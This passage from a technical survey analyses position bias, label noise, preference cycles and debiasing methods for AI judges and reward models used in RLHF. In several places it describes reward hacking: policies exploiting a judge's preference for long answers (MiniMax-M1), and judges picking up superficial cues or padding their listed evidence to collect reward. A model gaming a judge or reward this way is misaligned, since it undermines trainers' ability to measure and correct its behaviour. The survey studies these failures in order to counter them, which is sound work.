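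The results on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, are less reassuring. The judge trained on both orders was right on 63.1% of pairs in the benchmark's original order and 51.4% in the reverse order. With the consistency reward, those figures became 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap was as large as before but in the opposite direction, which suggests that the slot preference had reversed, as it did in Writing-Zero.

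Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which avoids slots by scoring each answer from 0 to 10 in a separate call. The judge received a reward if the better answer of a pair got the higher score. Its consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness was 53.8%, ten points above the best pairwise version, and it gave equal scores on 9.4% of pairs. If a pipeline scores each answer once, the scores also can't form a preference cycle, and four answers need 4 calls instead of 12.

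### Pooling the two orders in GRPO

J1 changes the reward, but a trainer can also change how GRPO uses it. Standard GRPO compares each judgment only with others on the same prompt, and it counts the two orders of a pair as separate prompts. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its judgments earn 1 when the better answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. The rewards within each order are identical, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing.

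Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce address this in *J4R* with Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO). The judge writes 16 judgments for each order, and the algorithm adds two advantages for each judgment. One compares the judgment with the 16 from the same order, and the other compares it with all 32. For the judge that always picks the first slot, the pooled mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Correct verdicts therefore get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so training discourages choosing by slot.

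Xu and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter judge that was consistent on 68.9% of JudgeBench pairs and right in both orders on 49.1%. They compared several ways of training it further on the same pairs:

| Training | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, slots balanced | 73.4% | 52.0% | 1 |
| Plain GRPO, every pair in both orders | 77.7% | 51.7% | 2 |
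| Pooled advantage only | 69.4% | 49.1% | 1 |
| EIS-GRPO | 81.1% | 56.9% | 1 |

Showing every pair in both orders took twice as long and improved consistency but not consistent accuracy. EIS-GRPO improved both. After training, a majority vote over 30 judgments raised consistent accuracy further, to 64.9%, so a good part of the remaining error was random. The training data consisted of reasoning and mathematics problems, and the judge became worse at assessing chat. Its score on a benchmark of helpful and harmless answers fell from 83.3% to 77.8%.

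*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method, PA-GRPO, which uses only the pooled advantage and adds a reward for agreement. It pairs each judgment made in one order with a judgment made in the other. Each judgment receives +1 or −1 for correctness, plus another +1 if the two chose the same answer or −1 if they didn't. In tests of three models on four judging benchmarks, PA-GRPO produced higher consistency than plain GRPO in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 12.3 points.

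The two papers report different results for pooling. In J4R, the pooled advantage alone barely changed the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that it alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency on MT-Bench from 80.6% under plain GRPO to 84.2%. The starting models, training pairs and reward scales all differed, so it isn't clear which of them explains the discrepancy.

PA-GRPO's neutrality also depends on the prompt format. The usual swap reverses the answers but leaves the labels in place, so the first answer is always called A. When the labels moved with the answers, the Llama judge's consistency on PreferenceBench fell from 87.2% to 66.9%. An auditor therefore can't rely on a published consistency figure if the judge will use a different prompt, even if only the labels differ.

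Trainers can also penalize order dependence in the loss function, without reinforcement learning. If p is the probability that the judge prefers answer A when A comes first, and q is the probability that it prefers A when A comes second, they can add a penalty proportional to (p − q)². The penalty is zero for a fair judge, but also for one that assigns each answer 50% every time or always picks the longer answer.

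### Whether consistency improves accuracy

Most of these results use consistent accuracy, which gives no credit for a flip and so makes consistency training look more effective than it is. If a judge that flips on a pair starts picking the same answer in both orders, its consistent accuracy rises whenever that answer is right, even if the judge is guessing.

The figures published in J1 and J4R are detailed enough to separate the two effects. In the table below, average accuracy is the mean over the two orders, and the last column gives the accuracy of the labels that remain after discarding flips. These two measures and the share of pairs that each judge got wrong in both orders are calculated from the published figures.

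| Judge and benchmark | Right in both orders | Right in one | Wrong in both | Average accuracy | Accuracy without flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B, both orders in data (PPE Correctness) | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% | 64.5% |
| J1 8B, consistency reward (PPE Correctness) | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| J4R, plain GRPO, slots balanced (JudgeBench) | 52.0% | 26.6% | 21.4% | 65.3% | 70.8% |
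| J4R, EIS-GRPO (JudgeBench) | 56.9% | 18.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% | 70.1% |
| J4R, plain GRPO, slots balanced (ReasoningJudgeBench) | 41.3% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 53.6% | 54.7% |
| J4R, EIS-GRPO (ReasoningJudgeBench) | 45.0% | 19.5% | 35.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |

J1's consistency reward didn't improve average accuracy. Pairs that the judge had judged correctly in only one order became correct in both or wrong in both at about the same rate. EIS-GRPO had average gains of about one point, but these could be chance on benchmarks of 350 and 1,483 pairs. A pipeline that uses one random order per pair, or counts verdicts that flip with order as ties, would get labels of about the same quality as before.

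When a pipeline discards flips, consistency training leaves it with more labels, but with J1's reward their accuracy falls from 64.5% to 61.7%. Flips had marked the pairs on which the judge was uncertain, and training removed some of these flips without making the judge better at comparing the responses.

The pointwise judge's ten-point lead also comes from how the measure treats flips and ties. If each tied score counts as half right, the pointwise judge's average accuracy is 58.5%, the same as the pairwise versions. For the 70-billion-parameter judges, the pointwise version scores 71.9% and the pairwise version 72.6%. Pointwise judging is simpler and takes less compute, but it isn't more accurate on this benchmark.

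PA-GRPO provides the best evidence that accuracy can improve too. It was more accurate than plain GRPO in 10 of the 12 comparisons, with the largest gains, 8.9 and 9.7 points, on JudgeBench. In those two cases, plain GRPO scored only 48% and 50% on a two-way choice. Some of plain GRPO's verdicts may have been unusable, in which case part of the gain would come from better formatting.

The largest model, Qwen3-32B, moved the other way on JudgeBench, with consistency rising from 74.2% to 75.2% and accuracy falling from 61.4% to 59.4%. The exact values are doubtful, because a judge's accuracy can't exceed its consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs it judges inconsistently, which comes to 55.8% for the later figures. The researchers must have counted some verdicts differently for different measures. Still, consistent accuracy also fell, from 45.1% to 43.4%.

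### What the rewards encourage

The reward schemes help explain these results. The next table shows a judge's total reward for two verdicts, one in each order, excluding small bonuses for length and format.

| Result on a pair | Correctness only | J1's consistency reward | PA-GRPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Right in one order | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Wrong in both orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |

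If a judge sees a pair of answers in both orders and is rewarded only for correctness, it earns more for being right in one order than in neither. J1's consistency reward removes that difference, and PA-GRPO reverses it, so a judge that is wrong in both orders earns more than one that is right in only one. Under either scheme, a judge that can't tell which answer is better earns the most on average by choosing the same answer in both orders.

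PA-GRPO multiplies its consistency term by a weight, λ, which is normally 1. When λ is 0.5, a judge that changes its verdict with the order of the answers gets the same reward as one that is wrong in both orders. Above 0.5, the judge that is wrong in both orders gets more. Zheng and colleagues tested weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on Llama-3.1-8B. As the weight increased, consistency on MT-Bench rose from 86.4% to 88.0% and then 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 77.6% and then 76.5%. Accuracy on JudgeBench barely changed, so the evidence for a trade-off is suggestive at most.

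To give the same verdict in both orders, an unsure judge has to rely on something in the text, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. A judge that always picks the longer answer is consistent, but a policy can trigger its errors by writing longer answers, whereas it can't choose its slot. Consistency training could therefore turn a defect that mostly adds noise into one that a policy can exploit. None of these experiments tests this directly, and Zheng and colleagues list the interaction with verbosity bias as an open question.

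### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Indirect evidence suggests that judges drift towards such shortcuts. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined judges' written reasons as well as their verdicts. They used pairs on which human annotators had agreed, and had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, describe the differences that justified each preference. They counted a verdict as spuriously correct if it named the right winner without citing matching evidence.

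They then trained a judge with a reward for correct verdicts only. Accuracy barely rose, from 74.5% to 75.1%, but spurious correctness rose from 10.8% to 22.5%, and the share of the key evidence that the judge cited fell from 68.3% to 54.1%.

The drift also seems to affect verdicts on harder material. In a companion test, the same kind of training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose judges that respond to style. One would expect this pattern from a judge that had learned superficial cues.

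Chen and colleagues propose RightDiff, a method in which the judge lists the differences between the answers, turns the important ones into criteria and applies each criterion before deciding. During training, a smaller model checks how many of the listed differences match the reference evidence. The reward is the product of that match score and the correctness of the verdict, so the judge gets no reward if its verdict is wrong or none of its listed differences match the evidence.

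The judge could exploit this reward too, so the checker counts only as many claims as the reference contains, and each claim can match only one reference item. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair, compared with 3.3 under the full method.

With RightDiff, accuracy reached 77.7% and spurious correctness fell to 4.6%. The drop in spurious correctness is partly a result of how the method works, because it rewards agreement with the same kind of model-written evidence that the test uses. The accuracy gain and the RM-Bench score, which rose to 76.1%, depend less on that evidence. The judge's written reasons may also not be what determined its verdict, since it could learn to cite the expected differences and still choose by length. A more direct check is to lengthen or reformat one answer without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes.

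## What flawed labels do to a reward model

Some of the judge's errors end up in the training labels even when a pipeline handles answer order carefully, and their effect on the reward model depends on their type. Random errors shrink the differences between scores but leave the ranking intact, while systematic errors can change the ranking. If the labels form a preference cycle, no set of scores agrees with all of them.

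### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose answer A deserves to beat answer B with probability p, and a random error reverses each label with probability e. A label can favour A because it was right and stayed that way, or because it favoured B and the error reversed it. The probability that the recorded label favours A is therefore

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, p′ is 0.74. A still wins most of the time, as it would at any error rate below 50%. But its margin over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which here reduces it from 30 points to 24.

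Detecting a smaller margin takes more labels. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2e)².

| Random error rate | An 80% preference becomes | Largest score gap the labels can support | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 3.9 | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 74% | 2.2 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 1.4 | 2.8 times |
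| 30% | 62% | 0.8 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.4 | 25 times |

The last column is accurate for close pairs but too low for clear ones. For example, the true factor is 1.9 at p = 0.8 and e = 0.1.

As a side effect, shown in the third column, random label errors shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If errors reverse 10% of labels, even an answer that should always win is labeled the winner only 90% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 2.2. True gaps of 1, 2 and 4 shrink to about 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which undoes a uniform shrinkage but not this uneven one.

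The cycle rates of current judges suggested random errors on only 2% to 3% of verdicts, which would raise the number of labels needed by about 9% to 13%. If the errors fall mainly on close pairs, those pairs would need a larger increase, to 2.6 times as many labels at the 19% error rate estimated earlier for neighbouring answers.

### An experiment with random labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much label noise a reward model can tolerate in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 8,700 pairs of answers that people rated on a seven-level scale from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). They then replaced a share of the ratings with levels chosen at random and retrained the model.

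Randomizing half the labels makes fewer than half of them wrong, because a random label still has a three in seven chance of pointing the right way. It has the same chance of pointing the wrong way and a one in seven chance of being a tie. The second column below is calculated from these odds, and the scores are accuracies on two benchmarks.

| Labels replaced | Preferences turned the wrong way | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
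|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The reward model lost about 9 points on RewardBench when half the labels were replaced with random ones, and it fell to roughly chance only when every label was random. The algebra predicts this pattern, because replacing half the labels halves the average margin and leaves its direction unchanged. By the same algebra, replacing half the labels should do about as much damage as discarding three-quarters of a clean dataset, although Afsharrad and colleagues did not run that comparison.

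The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because the results have no error bars and some scores move in ways that label noise can't explain. For example, RewardBench's reasoning score rose from 0.619 with half the labels replaced to 0.724 with three-quarters replaced. The text also describes performance with 25% replaced as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench, where it was about 4 points lower.

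The experiment also used an unusual loss. Its reward model learned thresholds that divide the gap between two scores into seven levels. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model is trained only on which response won, so it might respond differently to the same noise.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method is also robust to "systematic shift noise", scoring between 0.808 and 0.846 on RewardBench even when they shifted up to 100% of the labels. The name is misleading because each label moved one level up or down with equal probability, so the errors had no overall direction. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The result therefore gives no evidence about a judge that consistently favours long answers.

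### From noisy labels to a trained policy

Benchmark accuracy only indirectly measures how good a policy the reward model will train. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how label noise affects the policy itself. They reversed some of the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments, and fitted reward models to score single answers. They then trained two policies on those rewards with GRPO, and DeepSeek-V3 rated the safety of the policies' answers on three benchmarks.

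Researchers compared ordinary training with SelectiveRM, a method that looks for answers with similar text but conflicting labels and excludes the labels that are hardest to reconcile with the rest. The user chooses the share of labels to keep, and the best share was roughly 1 minus the noise rate.

| Policy and safety benchmark | Ordinary reward model | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.727 | 0.745 |
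| Qwen2.5-7B, FFT | 0.217 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAN | 0.658 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA2-7B, HarmBench | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| LLaMA2-7B, FFT | 0.784 | 0.820 |
| LLaMA2-7B, DAN | 0.782 | 0.795 |

The policies improved by 1 to 5 points. The reward models improved more visibly. With the same two base models, they explained about 73% of the variance in the clean test labels, up from about 64%. Some of the reward models' gain therefore reached the policies, but this comparison can't measure the full harm from the noise because Pan and colleagues did not train a policy on the original labels.

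Pan and colleagues also used Cleanlab, a tool for finding mislabelled data, to estimate the noise in public datasets. It flagged 6.1% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which came from a language model, and 47.8% of those in SHP, which came from people. The SHP figure probably means that Cleanlab could not predict those preferences from the text, since binary labels would carry no information if half of them were reversed.

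A tool of this kind flags labels that break a pattern. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, its mistakes are part of the pattern, so the tool will miss most of them. SelectiveRM has the same weakness, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors resemble the patterns in correct labels.

### Why more data doesn't fix systematic errors

Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the judge adds 1.5 points for length. The judge then prefers the longer, worse answer 62% of the time. With ten labels on such pairs, a majority favours the better answer 13% of the time, and with 100 labels, less than 1% of the time. Collecting more labels therefore makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking.

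More generally, the expected squared error of an estimate is

(systematic error)² + variance / number of labels.

Only the second term falls as the dataset grows. With infinite data, a flexible enough reward model would learn the judge's preferences perfectly, including its bias toward longer answers.

Randomising the order of the answers turns position bias into noise, but it doesn't remove a bias towards length, because the judge favours the longer answer in either position.

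### Order effects in a scoring rubric

Scoring answers one at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but it can introduce another order effect. Pointwise judges often receive a rubric that lists the possible scores and describes each one. Choosing a score from that list resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and the judge may favour a score because of its place in the list.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested six open-weight judges for position bias in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026). They rotated the five score options so that each score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would then choose each place 20% of the time. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

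According to Xu and colleagues, changing only the order of the options changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. The order must affect some answers' scores more than others, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. Ties may account for some of these changes. With about four answers per prompt and a five-point scale, several answers can easily share the top score, and a small change then decides which one wins.

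The study measured rankings and did not train a reward model, so the harm to training is unknown. But a pipeline normally uses the same rubric for every answer, so the error recurs in every label, and collecting more labels with that rubric will not remove it.

Shuffling the options between calls and averaging the scores is an easy precaution. Using ten different orders instead of repeating one order ten times raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human scores by about 0.08 on both datasets with human ratings. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had little bias, the gain was only about 0.02. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Xu and colleagues also found that the order of the criteria affects the scores when one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, so a pipeline that uses such prompts should shuffle the criteria as well.

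### No set of scores fits a cycle

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. A reward model scores responses on a single scale, which can't represent this cycle, so training can only approximate these preferences.

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, because the predicted number of wins for each answer must equal the number in the data. A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 20% of those with C, an average of 50%, and B and C also average 50%. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair and captures none of the three preferences.

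This result is fairly harmless because a policy gains nothing by moving from one of these answers to another. The outcome is worse when the data contain only part of the cycle. Without the comparison between C and A, the reward model can fit the other two preferences exactly. An 80% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so A leads B by 1.39, B leads C by 1.39, and A leads C by 2.77. The model then predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, whereas the judge would choose A only 20% of the time.

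The missing comparison determines which answer ranks first. Without the pair A and B, the same judge would produce the ranking B, C, A. Uneven sampling has a similar but weaker effect. If C and A are compared half as often as the other pairs, the reward model predicts a 65% chance that A beats C.

Preference data normally leaves some pairs uncompared, because comparing every pair among many answers is expensive. The answers in a cycle can also belong to different prompts. If a judge prefers style A to style B on some prompts and B to C on others, the reward model may learn to rank A above C, even if the judge would prefer C in a direct comparison.

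### The general condition

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the condition for a perfect fit. Write W(A, B) for the log-odds that A beats B. A single set of scores can reproduce the preferences only if

W(A, B) + W(B, C) + W(C, A) = 0

for every three answers. The reason is that each W would have to equal a difference between two scores, and the differences cancel around the loop. In the 80% cycle, the sum is 3 × 1.39 = 4.16.

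Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the excess loss that a cycle causes, which grows with the square of this sum. In the 80% example, the bound is about 0.05 per comparison and the actual excess loss is 0.19, so the bound establishes that the cycle causes some loss but underestimates how much.

Preferences can fail this condition without forming a cycle. Suppose answer A truly leads B by 2, B leads C by 2, and A leads C by 4. If random errors reverse 10% of the labels, the leads shrink to about 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. The sum is now 1.42 + 1.42 − 2.05 = 0.79, although the judge still ranks the answers consistently. The best fit keeps the correct ranking, and its excess loss is less than 0.005, roughly one-fortieth of the loss in the cycle. An auditor who finds a nonzero sum should therefore check whether the preferences form a cycle.

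Dong and colleagues studied pooled human preferences, which can form cycles even if each person is consistent, because people rank the answers differently. The same algebra applies to an AI judge, but its cycles have different causes.

They also argue that representing the answers in more detail involves a trade-off. It lets a reward model distinguish A from C, instead of giving them equal scores and losing information about their difference, but it also exposes the model to any cycle that includes both. In experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chat answers, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

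That finding is not a good reason to use a less detailed reward model. In the paper's setup, each more detailed representation keeps all the distinctions of the one before it. A model can therefore always assign the same scores as before, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. If the measured loss rose, fitting or estimation must have caused it.

### Removing cyclic training data

The obvious repair is to delete the verdicts that cause cycles, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did for a judge's training data in *ELSPR*. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare the answers of 14 models to each question in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Then they looked for groups in which a chain of wins and ties leads from each answer to every other. They ranked the answers in each group by number of wins and kept only the verdicts that agreed with this ranking.

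The filter removed about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to act as a judge, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. They repeated this for five datasets and obtained these averages:

| Measure | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a non-transitive group | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with human annotators | 66.5% | 67.1% |

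Removing a random 20% of the data instead had little effect on non-transitivity, so it matters which verdicts are removed. Filtering clearly made the judge more consistent, but there is little sign that it made the judge more accurate. Its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points on a test of about 650 questions, which could easily be chance.

The fall in non-transitivity may also have more to do with answer order than with cycles. Yu and colleagues count flips as ties, and their measure of non-transitivity includes groups that violate transitivity only because of a tie. That explains why their figures are much higher than the cycle rates of 5% to 8% in recent judges. The filter also removes at least one of the two verdicts on every flip, because contradictory verdicts can't both agree with the ranking. A judge trained on what remains has seen fewer examples of choosing an answer by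 its position, and this alone could lower its non-transitivity score.

Yu and colleagues trained a judge, so the effect of their filter on a reward model is untested. The earlier example suggests it would be small. In a complete three-answer cycle, every answer has one win, so the filter would delete all the verdicts, but a reward model would learn nothing about the three answers even if the verdicts were kept. When one comparison is missing, there is no cycle to detect, so the reward model would still make the misleading 94% prediction. The filter would also keep systematic errors that produce a consistent ranking, such as a preference for longer answers.

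### Correcting AI labels with human labels

Measuring a judge's systematic error requires labels from a more reliable source. Two recent methods combine a large set of AI labels with a small set of human labels. In both, the judge also labels the pairs that humans labelled, and the difference between its labels and the human labels on those pairs is an estimate of its bias.

Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 68% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The correction subtracts the 15-point difference from 68%, giving an estimate that people would prefer the longer answer in 53% of the 10,000 pairs.

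Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the training loss. Their Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO) minimises

loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label),

where the average is over the human-labelled pairs. The weight w corrects for any difference between the policies that wrote the two sets of answers. It equals the probability that the AI-labelled set's policy would write both answers, divided by the probability that the human-labelled set's policy would.

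These weights are a practical weakness because a language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the ratio between the two policies' probabilities averages 1.01 per token, it reaches about 7 for a 200-token answer and more than 50 for a pair of such answers. A few pairs can then dominate the correction. Capping the weights prevents this but brings back some of the bias. The simplest solution is to collect human labels on answers from the same policy that wrote the AI-labelled ones, because every weight is then 1.

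The corrected loss can also encourage memorisation. When the judge and the human agree on a pair, the losses computed from their labels cancel. When they disagree, the losses differ by exactly the gap between the two responses' scores. Training then pushes the gap towards the human's choice with the same force however large it already is, whereas the ordinary loss stops pushing once the gap is wide. A large model could keep lowering its loss by memorising the few human-labelled pairs without learning anything general, so the method needs early stopping or some other restraint.

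Xia and colleagues also propose Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), which estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to those of a reference policy. DIPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, so cyclic preferences don't violate its assumptions. Xia and colleagues report that, in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, both methods came close to a model trained entirely on human labels.

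### How many human labels the correction needs

Subtracting the full difference removes the bias, but the human labels limit how precise the corrected estimate can be. In the example with 500 human-labelled pairs, if the judge and the humans disagree on a quarter of them, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. An estimate from the 500 human labels alone has the same standard error, so the 10,000 AI labels add almost no precision.

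Giving the AI labels a weight of about 0.55 instead of 1 reduces the standard error to 1.9 points, as much as collecting a third more human labels would. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the benefit of any unbiased correction of this type is limited. Unless the AI and human training signals are perfectly correlated, its variance can't fall below a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels, no matter how many AI labels are added.

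Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some bias in exchange for less variance. With abundant AI labels, the best strength for the correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the judge's bias and S/n is the variance floor. A value of 1 removes the bias completely, and a value of 0 trusts the judge. In the example, a bias of 15 points gives a = 0.98, so the correction should be almost complete. If the bias were only 2 points and the variances stayed the same, a would be 0.52. The typical error would then fall from 1.9 points to 1.4.

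In training, B and S describe errors in the gradient, which is the direction each update moves the model. Nobody knows B and S in advance, so ABC-Align estimates them from each batch of data and adjusts the correction as training proceeds. The choice of a matters most when there are few human labels, but that is also when it is hard to distinguish a small bias from a moderate one.

Frankel and colleagues report that when human labels are scarce, their method outperforms earlier ones for reward models, DPO and GRPO. Their largest experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model, and the one with DPO used UltraFeedback, whose original labels come from a language model. That experiment therefore probably measures how well the method recovers a trusted set of labels, not how well it matches human preferences.

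Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so any bias that people share with the judge will remain. ABC-Align also assumes that the human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs come from the same distribution, while DDPO relies on its weights to correct for any difference. Both assumptions become unsafe as training changes the policy's answers. A correction measured on early answers may not apply to later ones, especially if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. A pipeline that relies on such a correction therefore needs new human labels on the policy's recent answers.

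## Using a pairwise judge as the reward

Instead of collecting new human labels to keep a reward model up to date as the policy changes, a pipeline can drop the reward model and use a pairwise judge to supply the reward during reinforcement learning. The judge compares each new answer with an opponent, and the policy earns more when its answer wins. Answer order can then affect the reward at every training step. How much damage this does depends on which opponent the pipeline chooses, how it orders the two answers, and how it scores a pair when swapping them changes the verdict.

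### Choosing the opponent

The most thorough design compares every answer in a group with every other. In *SERL* (2025), an answer's reward is its win rate in these comparisons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also compares all pairs. Its judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reasons about two answers, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the group, and 16 answers make 120 pairs. NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a circular design that compares each answer only with the next one in the list, and the last with the first, so 16 answers need 16 comparisons.

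Using a stored reference answer also reduces computation. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a method from ByteDance. For each prompt, the method samples several answers from the starting model and keeps the one that a pointwise reward model scores highest as the reference. The policy's reward is the probability that its answer beats this reference.

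The quality of the reference has a small effect. In tests on a small model, the trained policy's overall score was 39.2 when the reference was a single sample, 41.7 when it was the best of 30 samples and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop between 30 and 50 to the pointwise reward model that picks the reference, because its choices become less reliable as it picks from more answers. Even the worst of five samples made a better reference than a single sample, and they attribute this to its steadier quality across prompts. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

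A stored reference becomes easier to beat as the policy improves. Rubric-ARM, the judge that writes criteria before comparing answers, avoids this by using the policy's own greedy answer (generated by choosing the most probable token at each step) as the reference. Xu and colleagues used this reward in online training with GRPO and raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average benchmark score from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the judge.

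Writing-Zero's algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one answer at random from a group of the policy's answers as the reference and has the judge compare every answer in the group with it. Jia and colleagues first considered reusing a good answer from an earlier group, but the policy soon improved beyond it.

### How published pipelines handle order

Pairwise-RL shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. An answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5, because position bias helps it in one order and hurts it equally in the other. Xu and colleagues also train their judge on both orders, with a small penalty for disagreement between its two verdicts. On two of three test sets, its accuracy in the two orders differed by less than a point. On the third, which contained unfamiliar prompts, it was 74.4% in one order and 70.5%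 in the other.

Rubric-ARM also judges each pair in both orders, and gives an answer half a win if the verdicts conflict. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also uses both orders, but leaves tied answers out of the update.

Some pipelines keep each answer in a fixed slot. One of the judge prompts in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) always puts the policy's answer first and the reference second. It instructs the judge to avoid position bias, but it also describes the second answer as high-quality and the first as one that "may need improvement". Those descriptions probably push the judge to favour the second slot, whatever preference it already had.

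To counter length bias, NVIDIA adjusts rewards for length in both Nemotron models and gives a bonus to concise answers that are also good. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that testing and correcting the judge before training often failed to stop the policy from exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The team therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge when they detected a problem. Slot bias also needs monitoring during training, because a judge that passed a swap test on early answers may behave differently on later ones.

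Another option is to compare the judge with an outside model during training. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software-engineering policy judges pairs of its own attempts. Every 10 training steps, the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts against those of Kimi K2.5, a larger model. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (1 means perfect agreement), was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. This check can reveal that a judge is drifting, but a swap test is needed to show whether presentation order is the cause.

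A swap test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained an evaluator to score pairs of replies, with a positive score favouring the first. The evaluator learned to prefer the first reply, and order contributed on average 1.5 times as much to its score as content did. Yet when the paper swapped the replies in 100 pairs as a check, it found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores and took this as a sign that the evaluator was responding to content.

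Correlation can't detect this kind of bias because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Suppose the content parts of three scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the evaluator adds 1.26 for the first slot, the average bonus in this case. The scores are 1.46, 1.76 and 2.06 in one order and 1.06, 0.76 and 0.46 in the other. Their correlation is −1, just as it would be without the bias, but every score is positive, so the reply in the first slot wins all six comparisons. Counting how often the preferred reply changes when the order is swapped would have exposed the problem.

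### When slot bias cancels

If every answer in a group is compared with the same reference and shown in the same slot, a constant position bias shifts all their win rates in the same direction. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes most of the effect. The bias can still make the reward less sensitive to differences between answers, because the logistic curve flattens as win rates approach 0% or 100%.

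For example, three answers might differ from the reference in quality by −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with each answer in the first slot when compared with the reference. The judge gives each answer one verdict, worth 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Slot bias b | Win rates of the three answers | Gap between best and worst | Groups in which all three get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38%, 50%, 62% | 24 points | 24% |
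| 1 | 62%, 73%, 82% | 20 points | 39% |
| 3 | 92%, 95%, 97% | 5 points | 85% |

When all three answers get the same verdict, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. A bias of 1 has relatively little effect. With a bias of 3, all three answers win in 85% of groups, so the pipeline needs about five times as many groups to get the same number of useful ones.

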